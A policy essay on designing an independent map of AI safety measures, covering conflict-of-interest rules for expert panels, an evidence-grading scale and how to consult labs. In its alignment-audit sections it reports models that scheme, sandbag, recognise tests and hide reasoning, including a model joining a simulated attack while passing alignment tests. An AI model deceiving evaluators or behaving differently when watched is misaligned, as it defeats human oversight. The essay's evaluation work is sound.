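The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argues in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, making it "impossible" for the European Commission to manage the resulting conflicts of interest on this panel. The group also predicts that AI companies will successfully challenge decisions if the panel is not objectively impartial. Taken literally, the argument about funding would rule out a large share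 of the people who understand the technology. But the group is right that a ban on jobs and contracts misses money that reaches experts through their employers.

### Safety research paid for with lab shares

Some of the money for AI safety research comes from people who have invested in the labs. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested in it. Both are among the largest private donors to AI safety research. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for SAFE. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, and a public share sale makes it much easier to turn shares into grants.

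Tallinn and Moskovitz had made fortunes before they invested in Anthropic, so their investments do not show how much of the field's money depends on the company's share price. The organisers would have to ask each funder what proportion of its wealth is in lab shares and treat a refusal to answer as a reason for recusal.

A pledge to give lab shares away moves part of the conflict of interest from the donor to the nonprofits that expect the money, because they gain if the share price rises. A rough measure of a nonprofit's exposure is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the share of its income that comes from the funder and *b* is the share of the funder's wealth held in lab stock. If a foundation provides 60% of a nonprofit's income and holds 40% of its own wealth in one lab's stock, the exposure is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the stock then loses half its value and the foundation cuts all its grants in proportion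 to its wealth, the nonprofit loses 12% of its income. That is more than it would lose if a lab that directly provided 10% of its income stopped giving.

The comparison overstates the pressure in one way, because a lab can punish a critic by ending a grant, whereas one unfavourable entry on a map will rarely move a share price. The bigger danger is that the foundation dislikes a verdict and withdraws its funding, which is 60% of the nonprofit's income. So an expert there may have good reason to worry about a funder's opinion of the labs even though she has never dealt with a lab herself.

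The organisers might set a threshold of 0.1, above which an expert from the nonprofit recuses themselves from entries where the lab has a stake. The organisers should still list smaller exposures.

The map's budget needs stricter rules, because a funder can influence every entry. The organisers should refuse money and free computing from labs and avoid funders who hold most of their wealth in lab shares. They should publish how much each donor gives and on what conditions. They should also collect the whole budget before work starts, so that no donor can stop paying after an unwelcome grade.

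### The UN's AI panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated and members to keep doing so afterwards, but the public has not seen their declarations. A June draft from the United Nations (2025) had only encouraged disclosure. The negotiators made it mandatory but dropped the draft's explicit mention of "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts.

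The resolution contains no rule on who assesses the declarations, whether the public may see them or when members must recuse themselves. It allows two members to have the same employer, and it encourages the private sector, among others, to contribute money as long as the contributions are made public. The resolution would not prevent a frontier lab from having two employees on the panel and paying part of the panel's costs.

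The Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* attributes the vagueness to a political compromise, since governments could not agree on detailed principles. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, so he knows the negotiations well but took a side in them.

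When UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the panel's members in February 2026, he described them as "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a UN transcript. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology company. Joëlle Barral leads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory, as SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* reported. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for their employers, but their employers still pay them. The rules suggested above would exclude Barral, and also Tadesse if the map counted Microsoft as a frontier lab.

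The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, Tucker and colleagues at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden criticised how little the panel had disclosed about its independence. The panel named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It gave no amounts or conditions, did not separate money from in-kind support, and published no declarations from individual members. Tucker and colleagues write that this is "not evidence of capture", but they want full declarations, a standing committee with recusal rules, and pooled funding so that no country's money is tied to a particular output.

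They also want a firewall between the scientists and the panel's secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy agenda. The United Nations' *FAQ* partly addresses this by stating that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. But on conflicts of interest, it only repeats that members have to disclose them.

Another of their criticisms applies to any map. The panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its own claims about what AI can do. Even 40 experts with no ties would not have solved that problem, which is why a map has to record who produced each piece of evidence. (Tucker and colleagues declare their own interests. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.)

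The dispute grew on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. That is a serious charge against a body that calls itself independent, but a tie to a lab's financier is weaker than a tie to the lab. How much it matters depends on whether the donor still owns shares and how much of a member's income comes from that donor. An acknowledged conflict also does not prove that any finding is biased. Published declarations of interest would let readers work out which findings to check.

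The panel may have better safeguards than it has shown. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, writes that the selection from more than 2,600 applicants included declarations, an assessment before nomination, and recusal where necessary. If so, the panel works much like the IPCC, with real checks that outsiders cannot inspect. The panel could publish a list of the recusals with very little effort.

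### How the panel handled dissent

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document disagreement among scientists as well as consensus. In its preliminary report (2026), the panel claims "a broad consensus" and adds that it does not expect any member to endorse every point, but it does not identify the points on which members differed. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel smoothed over disagreements it should have made visible.

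Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described the method at the launch. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, she said that a group of 40 builds "toward the center" and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on", which is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer that some of the 40 might not agree with everything in the report.

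Writing down only what every member accepts also gives a lot of power to a member with a conflict of interest, because one person out of 40 can weaken any sentence. If the members voted and published the count instead, that person would have one fortieth of the vote and would have to object openly. A negotiated sentence can also mislead in either direction, by understating a danger or by leaving out good evidence that a danger is small.

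The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its report in about six weeks, so lack of time may explain the missing minority views. It will have longer for its next annual report, which is due for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

### Vendors, governments and convictions

Experts who are free of the labs can still have a strong interest in the map's conclusions. Companies that sell safety services, for example, gain when a map rates those services highly. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) are unusually frank about their own interests in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda from the research organisation RAND and several partners. Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, which tests and audits AI systems for frontier labs and governments, and two of them own shares in it. A fourth co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that makes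 tools for monitoring AI agents.

The disclosure statement lists the recommendations that could bring each company more business. For example, the agenda calls for specifications for high-quality red-teaming (simulated attacks on a system), which Irregular sells. The experts consulted ranked that recommendation second for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's researchers had helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the ranking, so a reader has reason to examine the method as well as the result.

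RAND gave the disclosure statement to its peer reviewers and asked them whether the method could favour the authors with conflicts and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. People building a map could copy both the statement and the questions. The statement is incomplete, however, because it does not discuss the author from Palo Alto Networks, which also sells security products.

In the running example, the rule would bar anyone who sells alignment audits from grading the entry on them. An auditor knows better than most people how audits fail, but her company could lose customers if she gave audits a low grade.

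Governments have interests too. The Inquirer reported that the US objected to the UN panel's "nontransparent" selection and refused to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to help guide the panel, while richer countries opposed giving governments any channel of influence during the negotiations over its design. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues consider the IPCC's most serious independence problem. Experts paid by a government should therefore recuse themselves when a map assesses that government's AI law.

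Public money can also give one person several connected roles that no single institution checks. Kahl's example is Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report for the British government, which awarded a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, the institute he founded. Bengio also advises the Alignment Project, a British research fund with money from government, industry and philanthropy. The fund granted up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, for a project he leads. The government says the advisers have no role in choosing who gets grants, but its answer to a question in the House of Lords did not cover which interests they declared or whether any of them recused themselves. Kahl stresses that he is questioning the institutions and is not accusing Bengio.

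The makers of a map have another reason to note such overlaps. The same person leads both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, so if the two reach the same conclusion, that is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent bodies.

Experts' prior convictions are the hardest of these biases to regulate. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that Bengio's concern with existential risk shaped the panel's report, and that such warnings serve as free advertising for the companies' products. Tucker and colleagues make the milder point that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe matches the research interests of prominent members, whose integrity they do not doubt.

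Holding a view should not disqualify an expert, since most people who have studied a subject for years hold one. But a group chosen entirely from people who expect a catastrophe, or entirely from people who think the idea is silly, will produce predictable grades. The organisers can ask candidates to state their views in writing and then choose people who disagree with one another.

### Choosing from 60 candidates

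Applying these rules strictly can exclude the specialists a map most needs. Suppose the organisers have 60 candidates. Fourteen work for a lab or own shares in one, and another 11 have had consulting pay in the past three years. Excluding those 25 leaves 35. Of these, 15 must recuse themselves from some entries because of their grants, free computing, employers or funders, and the other 20 have no ties that the rules count.

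The losses are uneven, even though the total looks adequate. In this invented breakdown, most of the people who can judge an alignment audit have worked with the labs, because the labs have the models.

| Speciality | Candidates | Excluded: job or shares | Excluded: recent pay | Must sometimes recuse | No tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | 16 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| AI security | 12 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
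| Biological risks | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Law and institutions | 14 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Safety engineering in other industries | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 20 |

Audit specialists make up 27% of all candidates but only 5% of those with no tie to a lab, while the share of lawyers and policy experts rises from 23% to 40%. If nobody corrects this, the map will have eight untied experts to grade a law that requires safety certificates, but only one to grade the audits behind those certificates. If every entry needs three graders and all four audit specialists with weaker ties must recuse themselves from audits, the audit entry will be two graders short.

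The easiest remedy is to recruit experts from outside the speciality. An engineer who has tested aircraft systems by planting faults can judge whether a test with a planted hidden goal was fair, and a statistician can judge whether the examiners found the goal more often than chance would predict. Neither needs to have worked at a lab. They may miss technical problems that would be obvious to an audit specialist, so at least one of the three graders should come from the field.

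The map's funders can remove some ties by paying for what a lab now provides. If two of the four recusing specialists each get free computing worth $50,000 from a lab, the funders could replace it for $100,000. The specialists would no longer depend on the lab for computing, though they might still feel grateful to it. Other ties lapse with time. If the 11 people with recent consulting pay received their last fees evenly over the past three years and take no more, about four of them will become eligible each year. Makers who update the map regularly will therefore gradually find more graders, unless the labs hire those people first.

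The people excluded for a job or shares can still supply facts and correct mistakes as witnesses, without grading anything.

If the entry is still short of a grader, the organisers can make an exception for one specialist with a weaker tie to a lab, such as a research grant. They should publish the specialist's name, the tie and the reason for the exception, and give the entry's grade both with and without that person's vote. If the two grades differ, readers should rely on the grade without that vote until the organisers find a replacement.

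## Deciding what goes on the map and grading the evidence

The experts should agree on the threat models before they collect any measures. A usable threat model states who or what causes the harm, what the AI system must be able to do, how the harm comes about and how bad it could be. A label such as "loss of control" is too vague. For the alignment audit, the threat model could read: "In training, a model acquires a goal that its developers did not intend. It recognises safety tests, behaves well in them, and pursues the goal after release, when it can reach computer systems that people depend on."

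There are too many candidate threat models to cover them all. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's list of AI risks had grown to over 1,700 entries by December 2025 (*Repository Update*, 2025). The experts might choose about 20 threat models, ranked by how severe the harm would be. If they chose by past incidents instead, they would leave out ASI. They also shouldn't simply copy the labs' lists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies tend to analyse a similar set of dangers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The experts should publish the threat models they rejected, with reasons, so that readers who disagree know what is missing.

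### What counts as one measure

The database of 831 mitigations mentioned earlier shows why a map needs a rule on this. The MIT AI Risk Repository team, led by Alexander Saeri, took 203 of the entries from a document by NIST, the US standards agency, and 170 from one by the British government, so two of the 13 documents supplied 45% of the total. California's Senate Bill 1047, a proposed AI safety law, supplied ten. The gap probably reflects how finely each document divides its advice more than how much protection it offers. The team calls all 831 entries "distinct", but its published method has no step for merging proposals that recur in several documents. If five documents recommend red-teaming, the database may hold five entries for it.

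A workable rule is to put two proposals in one entry if the same experiment would test both. Suppose one group of auditors can only chat with a model, while another can also inspect its internals. The second group might find a hidden goal that the first would miss, so the map needs two entries. Two firms that offer the same kind of audit with the same access need only one entry. "Red-teaming" would have to be split, because documents use the term for different methods and different people.

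Some good ideas don't satisfy the rule. Saeri's team could not classify 16 of its entries, including "avoiding hype" and "safety culture". Safety culture may matter a great deal, but no lab can adopt it in a single step. A map can instead record it as an assumption behind other measures, such as audits, which are of little use if staff are afraid to report bad results.

### How to search

Saeri's team used purposive sampling, which means picking documents for their relevance without searching everything. It started with documents it already knew, followed their references and looked for work by prominent authors and organisations. It kept 13 documents from 2023 to 2025, all in English and mostly from the US, the EU and the UK. This method collects widely discussed proposals quickly, but it is a poor way to find neglected ones. The team acknowledges that it did no systematic search and consulted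 few outside experts.

For each measure, the researchers recorded an identifier, a name and a description. They had planned to rely heavily on language models for this work and tried several versions of Claude and ChatGPT. Partway through, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, they discovered that the models missed some measures, merged several into one and occasionally invented them, so they went back and checked every document by hand. The models were more useful for suggesting which category a measure belonged in, because a person reviewed each suggestion.

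Arb Research, which surveys technical AI safety work every year, had similar trouble. For its *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), it gathered more than 3,000 links and used a language model to filter and sort them. The model systematically left things out, so the reviewers went through the links themselves.

Both teams used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A new team can test a newer model by extracting the measures from a few documents by hand, running the model on the same documents, and publishing how many measures it missed and how many it made up. The team should also check whether a lab's model tends to drop or soften criticism of that lab.

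The map's makers also need to search separately for evidence that measures fail. Arb Research looked for critiques through citations and forum links, but says its coverage of them is probably "severely lacking". It also keeps a "graveyard" of inactive research, and the map should do the same. An abandoned measure is worth an entry if somebody knows why people gave up on it.

Researchers have already done much of the collecting for laws and policies. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that researchers at CSET and MIT have classified more than 1,000 governance documents by risk, industry, legislative status and other categories.

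### How to classify

Saeri's team took the measures from four documents and tried five ways of sorting them: by stage of risk management, by stage in an AI system's life, by who acts, by the risk addressed, and by whether the measure targets the technology or people's behaviour. A combination of the life-cycle and technology-or-people schemes fitted the most measures. The team then went through three rounds of testing it on a new document and revising it. The final version has four categories and 23 subcategories, which cover 815 of the 831 measures (98%).

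| Category | Measures | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | |

The team kept adjusting the categories until the measures fitted, which makes the 98% figure less impressive. It aimed for breadth and admits that this made the scheme less coherent. "Risk management" covers measures ranging from formal hazard analysis to the checks a company makes before buying an AI product. An alignment audit could go under testing and auditing, model alignment or third-party access.

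These numbers count proposals, including 127 forms of testing and auditing. The team says it did not evaluate how well the measures work, what they cost or how they affect one another.

Arb Research organises its review into about 70 research agendas, each a body of work by people with similar methods or aims. Each entry describes how the work is supposed to reduce risk, and many also list funders and published critiques. The "target case" field shows how hard an agenda's researchers expect alignment to be. Researchers working on the average case may assume that models rarely deceive anyone, while those working on the worst case assume that models seek power and hide it well. This field is the most useful in the review because it shows which measures would work only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

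The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects, though they asked roughly 50 specialists to check the draft. They excluded misuse, security and nearly all policy from the review. Their funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds several of the agendas in the review, which an independent map should disclose.

Ziosi and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, list unsolved problems instead of measures. For each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, they record who could work on each problem and which of three types it is. In the first type, scientists disagree; in the second, AI does not fit established risk management; and in the third, people know what to do but do it badly. Funders can use these types to judge whether more research would help. Making a model permanently forget dangerous knowledge needs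 research because nobody yet knows how to do it. Labs' secrecy about how they use new models internally is a failure of practice, and more research would do little to fix it.

For mitigation, Ziosi and colleagues borrow a ranking from safety engineering that puts safe design above guards, and guards above warning labels. They therefore start with measures that act on training data, then move outwards to the model, the surrounding system and society. But they doubt that the ranking holds for AI. Filtering the training data seems to stop models from learning some complex science, yet it works poorly against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A measure therefore still needs evidence that it works, whatever its place in the ranking.

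An independent map should primarily link threat models to measures, with the other schemes available as tags. This takes extra work because four of the 13 documents in the MIT scan do not connect their measures to risks. Saeri's team calls making those connections a "critical next step". Where a source does not name a threat model, the map's experts will have to supply one and mark it as their own judgement.

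### The fields of an entry

Besides a name and a grade, each entry needs eight fields: threat model, mechanism, assumptions, the capability level at which the measure is meant to work, best evidence, who produced and paid for that evidence, known failures, and an expiry date. SAFE's template already covered how a measure works and what its limitations are. Most of the other fields make it harder to present a weak measure as a strong one.

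Assumptions are easy to leave out because supporters of a measure rarely state them. Arb Research states them well for "iterative alignment", the routine practice of correcting a model's outputs through further training. Its entry lists about ten, including that deception is hard for a model that hasn't practiced it. A reader who rejects that assumption can see that the measure offers less protection than it seems to.

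Because a measure can work for AGI and fail for ASI, the capability field needs separate parts for today's models, AGI and ASI.

### A five-step evidence grade

No standard scale exists for grading AI safety measures, so the one below is a proposal. It adapts the Oxford levels of evidence, which doctors use to judge how well research supports a treatment. The Oxford scale runs from level 5, reasoning about how a treatment ought to work, to level 1, a systematic review of randomised trials. Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011) note in *The 2011 Oxford CEBM Evidence Levels of Evidence (Introductory Document)* that people can use the scale even where no systematic reviews exist, as is usual in AI safety. The proposed scale reverses the numbering so that a higher grade means better evidence.

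| Grade | Condition | Nearest Oxford level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argued only: there is a reasoned case but no test | 5 |
| 2 | Demonstrated: someone reports that the measure worked, without a comparison | 4 |
| 3 | Compared: a controlled test shows the effect, for example on models whose faults the testers planted | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | Confirmed: a team that passes the map's conflict-of-interest rules finds the effect in a controlled test | None |
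| 5 | Replicated by independent teams under adversarial conditions: at least two such teams find the effect while trying to make the measure fail | 1, loosely |

The Oxford levels have no step for independence, but there is a precedent for considering it in education. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity, uses padlocks to rate the evidence for teaching methods. Its *EEF Toolkit summary* lists independence among the criteria, along with how recent the studies are and how closely they resemble ordinary classrooms. The adversarial condition is there because a model, unlike a drug, may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

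Graders should grade each claim separately, since one measure can support several. "Audits find planted goals in today's models" might earn a 3, while "audits find hidden goals in ASI" stays at 1. The grade measures the quality of the evidence, not the size of the effect. If two teams showed beyond doubt that a measure catches only 5% of hidden goals, that claim would earn a 5, so the entry has to state the size of the effect next to the grade.

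The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (2011) lets graders lower a level if the studies are poor, imprecise or inconsistent, if the effect is very small, or if the studies do not match the question. The map should use all of these rules. Oxford also lets graders raise a level for a very large effect. The map should not allow this, because a lab could then skip independent confirmation by reporting a spectacular result about its own product.

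Suppose a lab plants hidden goals in ten small models and leaves another ten alone. Its auditors, who don't know which are which, flag nine of the models with hidden goals and one of those without. The claim that the audit detects hidden goals in small models gets a 3 because the test was controlled. The same claim about the lab's flagship model gets a 2 because the models tested were much smaller. If a university team with no ties to the lab then gets a similar result on a model of the flagship's size, the grade for the flagship rises to 4.

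A weakness of the scale is that it combines the quality of an experiment with the independence of the people who ran it, so a mediocre university study can outrank an excellent one by a lab. Graders can mark the university study down for poor quality, but they may disagree about how far. Readers who care less about independence can use the field that records who produced the evidence to make their own ranking.

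Researchers rarely test laws in controlled experiments, so a careful comparison of similar countries with and without a law could count as a 3, as long as the graders explain what else might account for the difference.

### The entry for an alignment audit

Most of the evidence for the running example comes from tests on existing models. Evaluators test for scheming, where a model pursues a hidden goal while pretending to be aligned, and for sandbagging, where it deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. They also measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it.

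| Field | Alignment audit before deployment |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A model with an unintended goal behaves well in tests and pursues the goal after release |
| Mechanism | Examiners study the model's answers, written reasoning and internal workings, and the lab repairs or withholds the model if they find such a goal |
| Assumptions | The goal leaves traces that examiners can find; the model cannot fool them; they have enough time and access; the lab acts on a bad result |
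| Capability level | Today's models: intended use. AGI: proposed, but untested. ASI: doubtful, because the model may be able to deceive any human examiner |
| Best evidence | Tests for scheming, sandbagging and evaluation awareness, as listed by Arb Research |
| Who produced and paid for it | Frontier labs, the British government's AI Security Institute, and nonprofits and their donors |
| Known failures | Newer models increasingly detect tests, according to OpenAI; red-teaming often misses faults before release, according to Ziosi and colleagues |
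| Grade | Today's models: 2 (provisional). AGI: 1. ASI: 1 |
| Expiry date | 7 April 2027, or earlier if a lab releases a much more capable model |

The grade of 2 is provisional because it doesn't take into account experiments with planted goals, the only kind that can show whether examiners miss anything. Sound experiments of this kind would raise the grade to 3 or higher.

An audit reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Ziosi and colleagues make the same point about monitoring systems, which detect problems but do not prevent them. Even an excellent audit protects nobody if the lab releases the model anyway, so an audit's entry on the map should link to whatever rule obliges the lab to respond to the findings.

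"Before deployment" also needs a definition. Labs often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know little about how labs decide to do this. A model with a hidden goal could do damage inside the lab weeks before an audit scheduled for the public release. The entry should therefore cover only audits done before any use beyond testing, with later audits treated as a different, weaker measure.

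Critics of this research, as summarized by Arb Research, argue that the test scenarios are "artificial and contrived" and that a model that seems to scheme may only be playing along with the scenario. If they are right, audits could produce false alarms as well as miss real dangers. Graders should ask for both error rates, because an audit could avoid missing any hidden goals simply by flagging every model.

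### Keeping entries current

A map goes out of date as new models replace the ones its evidence describes. The MIT database of measures is described as "living", but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* still gave the total as 831 measures from 13 documents in February 2026, the same as in July 2025. During those months the group did add nine frameworks and about 200 entries to its list of risks. The group's *Explore the Frameworks in the AI Risk Mitigation Database* mentions a systematic review of measures in progress, which may explain the delay.

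Expiry dates solve part of the problem because they take effect even when nobody has time to update the map. The Education Endowment Foundation's padlock ratings work in a similar way. According to its *Updating the Toolkit*, a topic can lose a padlock if fewer than three of its reviews are from the past three years. Three years is far too long for AI, so a map could lower an entry's grade by one step after six months unless a grader confirms that the evidence still applies to the leading models. Entries on laws could last longer because legal text changes less often.

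Categories also go out of date. Arb Research reworked its top-level categories in 2025 and expects to adapt the scheme again in coming years. If each entry has a permanent identifier and its old tags stay on record, mapmakers can rearrange the map without breaking every comparison with earlier editions.

### Gaps, and searches that only look like gaps

To find gaps, the experts can arrange the entries in a grid, with threat models as rows and capability levels as columns, and write the best grade in each cell. An empty cell means the map has no measure for that danger at that level. A cell with a dozen entries, all graded 1, is also a gap, because nobody has tested any of them. Almost all the grades in the ASI column will be 1s however much work people do, so a 1 there is not a sign of neglect.

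A cell may also be empty or nearly empty because of how people searched. In the MIT scan, only nine of the 831 entries, about 1%, are for "model alignment", which covers technical methods to make AI follow human values and intentions. Those nine come from five of the 13 documents. Saeri's team had looked for documents that propose measures for organisations, while most alignment techniques appear in research papers. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full-time on iterative alignment alone, but a funder who saw only the scan might conclude that hardly anyone works on alignment.

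The *Shallow Review* has the opposite gap. It sorts its agendas by which of 13 hard problems each would help with if it succeeded, and an agenda can count towards several. Twenty-nine address the danger that goals learned in training go wrong in new situations, and 26 the danger that a superintelligence fools its human supervisors. Only three address the danger that somebody else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first. That is largely a policy problem, and the reviewers had excluded policy.

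The review lists no agendas under one problem, which is that the plans needed to prevent an AI catastrophe may be too complicated for people to check. This apparent gap may come from how the reviewers labeled the research. They put research on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge work they could not check alone, under other problems, and they call their labels a "best guess".

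How hard reviewers search also makes a large difference to what a map includes. The *Shallow Review* had about 300 links in 2024 and about 800 in 2025, while its reviewers estimated that the field was growing around 20% a year. That growth would account for only 60 of the 500 added links, so most of the rest presumably came from looking harder. The *Methodology* page warns that leaving out a paper or a researcher is "not strong negative evidence" about relevance.

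A map's makers can estimate how many measures they have missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 30 measures against hidden goals, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If its 24 measures are also 60% of all there are, the total is 40. Together the teams found 36 different measures, so about four are missing. In general, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*, where *a* and *b* are the two teams' counts and *m* is the overlap. With an overlap of only six, the estimate would be 120, and the teams would have found 48 of them.

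The formula assumes the searches are independent. If both teams start from the same famous reports, they will find and miss the same measures, and the estimate will be too low. The formula also doesn't work for an empty cell, which has no overlap to count. But if the two searches found nearly everything in the neighbouring cells, an empty one is more likely to be a real gap. The map should mark such a cell "searched, nothing found", with the date and search terms, and mark cells that nobody has searched as "not searched".

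## Consulting the labs without giving them a vote

Some evidence about safety measures exists only inside the labs, including unreleased models, training details, records of internal incidents, failed experiments and the cost of each measure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples that bear on alignment audits. While OpenAI was training its o3 model, the rate at which the model remarked on being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. An auditor who sees only the finished model would miss that rise. A model can also learn during training to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning.

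Anthropic screens its training tasks for flaws that could teach a model to seek power, but it has not measured how well the screening works, and some flawed tasks got through. It has also disclosed that its automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a model it calls "Hacker-Opus", even though the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this failure of the tests, which belongs in the "known failures" field of the audit entry. They also can't easily learn the burdens on a lab, such as how many days an audit adds to a release.

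The map needs evidence from the labs because they have firsthand knowledge of the safety measures they use. Their involvement also gives them a stake in how those measures are judged, so they should not have a vote on the map's conclusions.

### A procedure in seven steps

| Step | Failure it prevents | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Send every lab the same written questions on the same day | A lab steers the inquiry towards its strengths | Labs negotiate the wording, or answer a different question |
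| Publish each answer, or log that a confidential one exists | Graders rely on private assurances | Graders cite conversations that are missing from the log |
| Let labs correct facts, but not grades | A lab presses for a kinder verdict | A grade changes after a lab's comments and no new fact explains it |
| Set a deadline and record silence after it | A lab stalls until the entry is out of date | The deadline moves for one lab only |
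| Limit confidentiality to listed subjects, with an end date | A lab hides embarrassment as a trade secret | Most of what a lab withholds is unfavourable |
| Take no money or computing from labs | The organisers fear losing it | A lab offers to cover "just the costs" |
| Give no lab a veto over publication | Bad findings never appear | Finished drafts sit with a lab's lawyers |

The questions should ask for dates and numbers, because a lab can answer "Do you take alignment seriously?" without revealing anything. For the audit entry, the organisers might ask:

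- How many models did you audit in the past year, and how many of the reports did you publish?
- Did each audit finish before your staff began using the model in their own work?
- When you planted hidden goals in test models, how many did the auditors find, and how many false alarms did they raise?
- Has an audit ever delayed or stopped a release?
- How many working days did the last audit take?

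METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote a detailed questionnaire on capabilities, internal use of AI and monitoring for its *Frontier Risk Report*. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all replied and let METR publish without their approval. But the published report leaves out some supporting context and does not mark each omission. A map should mark each one with a line such as "one figure withheld at the lab's request."

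Corrections need the most care. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving companies set points at which they can correct errors in a draft and supply missing context, with their responses on the record. The article that Philip Morris executives commented on before its conclusions changed shows how this can go wrong. The organisers can reduce the danger by settling the grade before sending the lab only the factual fields of the entry. If the graders then change the grade because of a correction, they should publish the old grade, the new one and the fact behind the change.

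A lab could fairly object that it cannot point out mistakes in reasoning it has not seen. It can point them out after publication, in a response that the organisers print beside the entry.

The deadline might be four weeks, with any extension given to every lab. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A map's organisers have a weaker right to do this because no lab has agreed to answer them, so they should instead grade each claim only on the evidence they can see. If a lab announces that its audit caught a hidden goal and then ignores questions about how, the claim stays at 2, the grade for a reported success without a comparison. The lab's silence should not lower the grade of alignment audits in general, since other teams may have better evidence.

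Labs also have good reasons to be cautious. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with a lab's answers. The organisers should therefore warn labs that they cannot promise to keep a document from a court. They should accept secrecy for subjects such as exploitable security flaws and customers' data, but a confidential answer should not raise a grade unless an independent expert has seen the evidence and can describe it publicly.

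Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary scrutiny can expose well-meaning companies to legal and reputational harm while shielding those that stay away. A questionnaire can do the same, because if one lab admits to three missed faults and another doesn't answer, readers may conclude that the first is worse. The refusal should therefore appear in the same place and type size as the admission.

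### Whether labs should take part at all

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is a prominent example of involving labs. It came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The contributors include nine people from frontier labs who took part in a personal capacity: four from Google DeepMind, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Eight academics wrote the first draft, the participants commented on it over several rounds, and the final text sets out "points of broad consensus".

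One argument for including labs is that competitors can share an interest in safety. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information, because a crash harms the whole industry. The document suggests that rival AI companies could likewise cooperate on risk thresholds, standards for managing risk and ways to verify claims. Lab staff also know which proposals would fail in practice, and companies may be more willing to adopt a measure that their own researchers helped to refine. But readers can't tell what the nine asked to change. Seeking consensus also gives weight to anyone who objects, as it did on the UN panel.

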